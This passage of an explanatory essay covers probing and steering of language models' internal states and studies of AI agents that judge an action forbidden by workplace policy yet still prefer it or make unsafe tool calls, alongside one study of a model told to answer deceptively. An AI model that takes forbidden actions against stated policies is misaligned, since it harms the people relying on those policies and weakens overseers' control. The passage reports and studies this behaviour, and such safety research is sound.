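A model can also look safe because it rarely uses tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in 11% to 24%. Command R's low figure in the other study has a similar explanation. It made calls for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

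Neither study shows whether a model recognised the harm when it acted. A refusal in chat shows only that the model could recognise the harm in that form. To find out whether it also did so while acting, researchers have to examine its internal states.

### Reading and changing internal states

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Qwen3 32B, for example, has 64 layers, and each list has 5,120 numbers. Researchers read these lists with a probe, a simple classifier trained on examples with known answers. The probe is usually linear, like the one used on the valve displays. If it also gives correct answers for new examples, the lists contain the information needed for those answers in a form the probe can use.

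To test whether the model itself uses the information, researchers change the list and check how the output changes. They can add numbers that shift the list in a chosen direction, remove part of it, or replace it with the list from another run.

```
reading:    score = w · h + b
changing:   h′ = h + α v

h = internal state     w, b = weights and constant the probe has learned
v = direction          α = strength of the push
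```

A signal that a probe can read may have no influence on the model. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from models that process sequences of brackets. After `( [ ] {`, the next closing bracket must be `}`, because `{` is the most recent bracket still open. Probes could read the most recent open bracket from the models' states, along with the number of open brackets and a measure of distance. Removing the signals for number and distance made almost no difference to performance, but performance collapsed when the researchers stopped the models from attending to the most recent open bracket.

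In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a less extreme version of this in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements true or false. They then split its internal state into thousands of features and listed those that mattered most to a truth probe and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

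Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in models that count objects in images, replacing some parts of the middle layers changed the answer even though probes could read little about the count there. So a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model missed the feature.

A probe can predict a model's behaviour very accurately and still be a poor guide to what controls it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting rules in the system prompt and the user's message, such as one asking for a bulleted list and the other for a numbered one. Before the model began its reply, a probe predicted which rule it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for predictions based on the conflict's type and wording. On four of the conflicts, the model followed the system prompt 13% of the time.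 Pushing its internal state in the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 16%, while pushing it along the average of the directions from four separate probes raised it to 53%.

### A judgement with little control over the action

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, used these methods to study the gap between models' judgments and their actions. They gave three models workplace scenarios with stated policies, for example on consent or approval. In one version, the model judged whether a proposed action should be allowed or blocked, and in the other it chose its next action from several tool calls. The main tests used 60 scenarios in which the action was possible but against the policy.

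| Model | Judged that the action should be blocked, but still preferred it |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 16 of 60 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 35 of 60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60 of 60 |

One possible explanation is that the models no longer represent the policy when they choose an action. To test this, the researchers trained a probe on the models' states during judgement and applied it to their states during action selection. Given one permitted and one forbidden action, the probe ranked them correctly 88% of the time for Qwen, 84% for Gemma and 76% for Mistral, where guessing would give 50%. These figures come from each model's best layer, so they are somewhat high. But the models' states still contained information about which action was permitted, even in kinds of scenario that were not in the probe's training data.

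The researchers then looked for a direction that pushed each model's judgement towards "block", and another that pushed its preference away from the forbidden action. Pushes along the first direction changed the preference only 1% to 4% as much as pushes of equal size along the second. This comparison slightly favours the second direction, which they had chosen for its effect on actions. In a stricter test, they put the judgement and the choice in one continuous text. Pushing the judgement state strongly towards "block" had no more effect on the later preference than a random push of the same size.

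Changing the judgement written in the prompt from "allow" to "block" just before the model chose moved all three models' preferences away from the forbidden action, by at least nine times as much as pushing the internal judgement did in the same experiment. For a model that already judges the action forbidden, the written word states a conclusion it could have reached from the rest of the prompt. But the word may also act as a new instruction as well as a reminder.

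Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the models preferred each action, without letting them carry any out. The results count against the idea that the models had lost the relevant information. But a readable signal doesn't prove that a model noticed the information, as the bracket models show. Also, in the judgement version, the models were asked directly whether the action was allowed. A model may judge this correctly when asked but not consider it while choosing a tool, much as radiologists find more lesions when told what to look for.

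Gupta and colleagues found signs of a different problem. An internal signal associated with refusing was weaker in four of their five models when tools were available, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the signal to its level in the chat version prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models'. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call at all. The two studies are compatible, because a model can retain information about a policy while its tendency to refuse weakens.

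### Comparing people and models

Eye tracking records what reaches a person but gives little information about what happens to it afterwards, whereas a probe measures a state that a model has already computed from the text. A model receives every word of its prompt, so it can't skip a line as a shopper can. For models, the closest equivalent to an unopened box is a file that an agent never opens, as in Yang and colleagues' study of contribution rules. The closest human equivalent to a probe would be a recording of brain activity, which neither label study included.

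The television buyers and the models still behaved in similar ways. Many of the people trying to save energy looked at the consumption figures but chose the wrong television, and the models favoured the forbidden action even though they contained information about the policy. The causes may be quite different, since the buyers may have misunderstood which number mattered, whereas the models had given the correct verdict when asked.

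In both cases, a verdict also had more influence than the facts behind it. "Excellent" changed people's choices more than kilograms of carbon did, and "block" changed the models' preferences although they had already been given the policy. A verdict saves the reader from having to evaluate the facts, but it may also act as a hint, like the greenhouse rating for cars. One could separate these effects by telling the reader that the verdict was calculated automatically from only the facts on the page, then checking whether it still made a difference.
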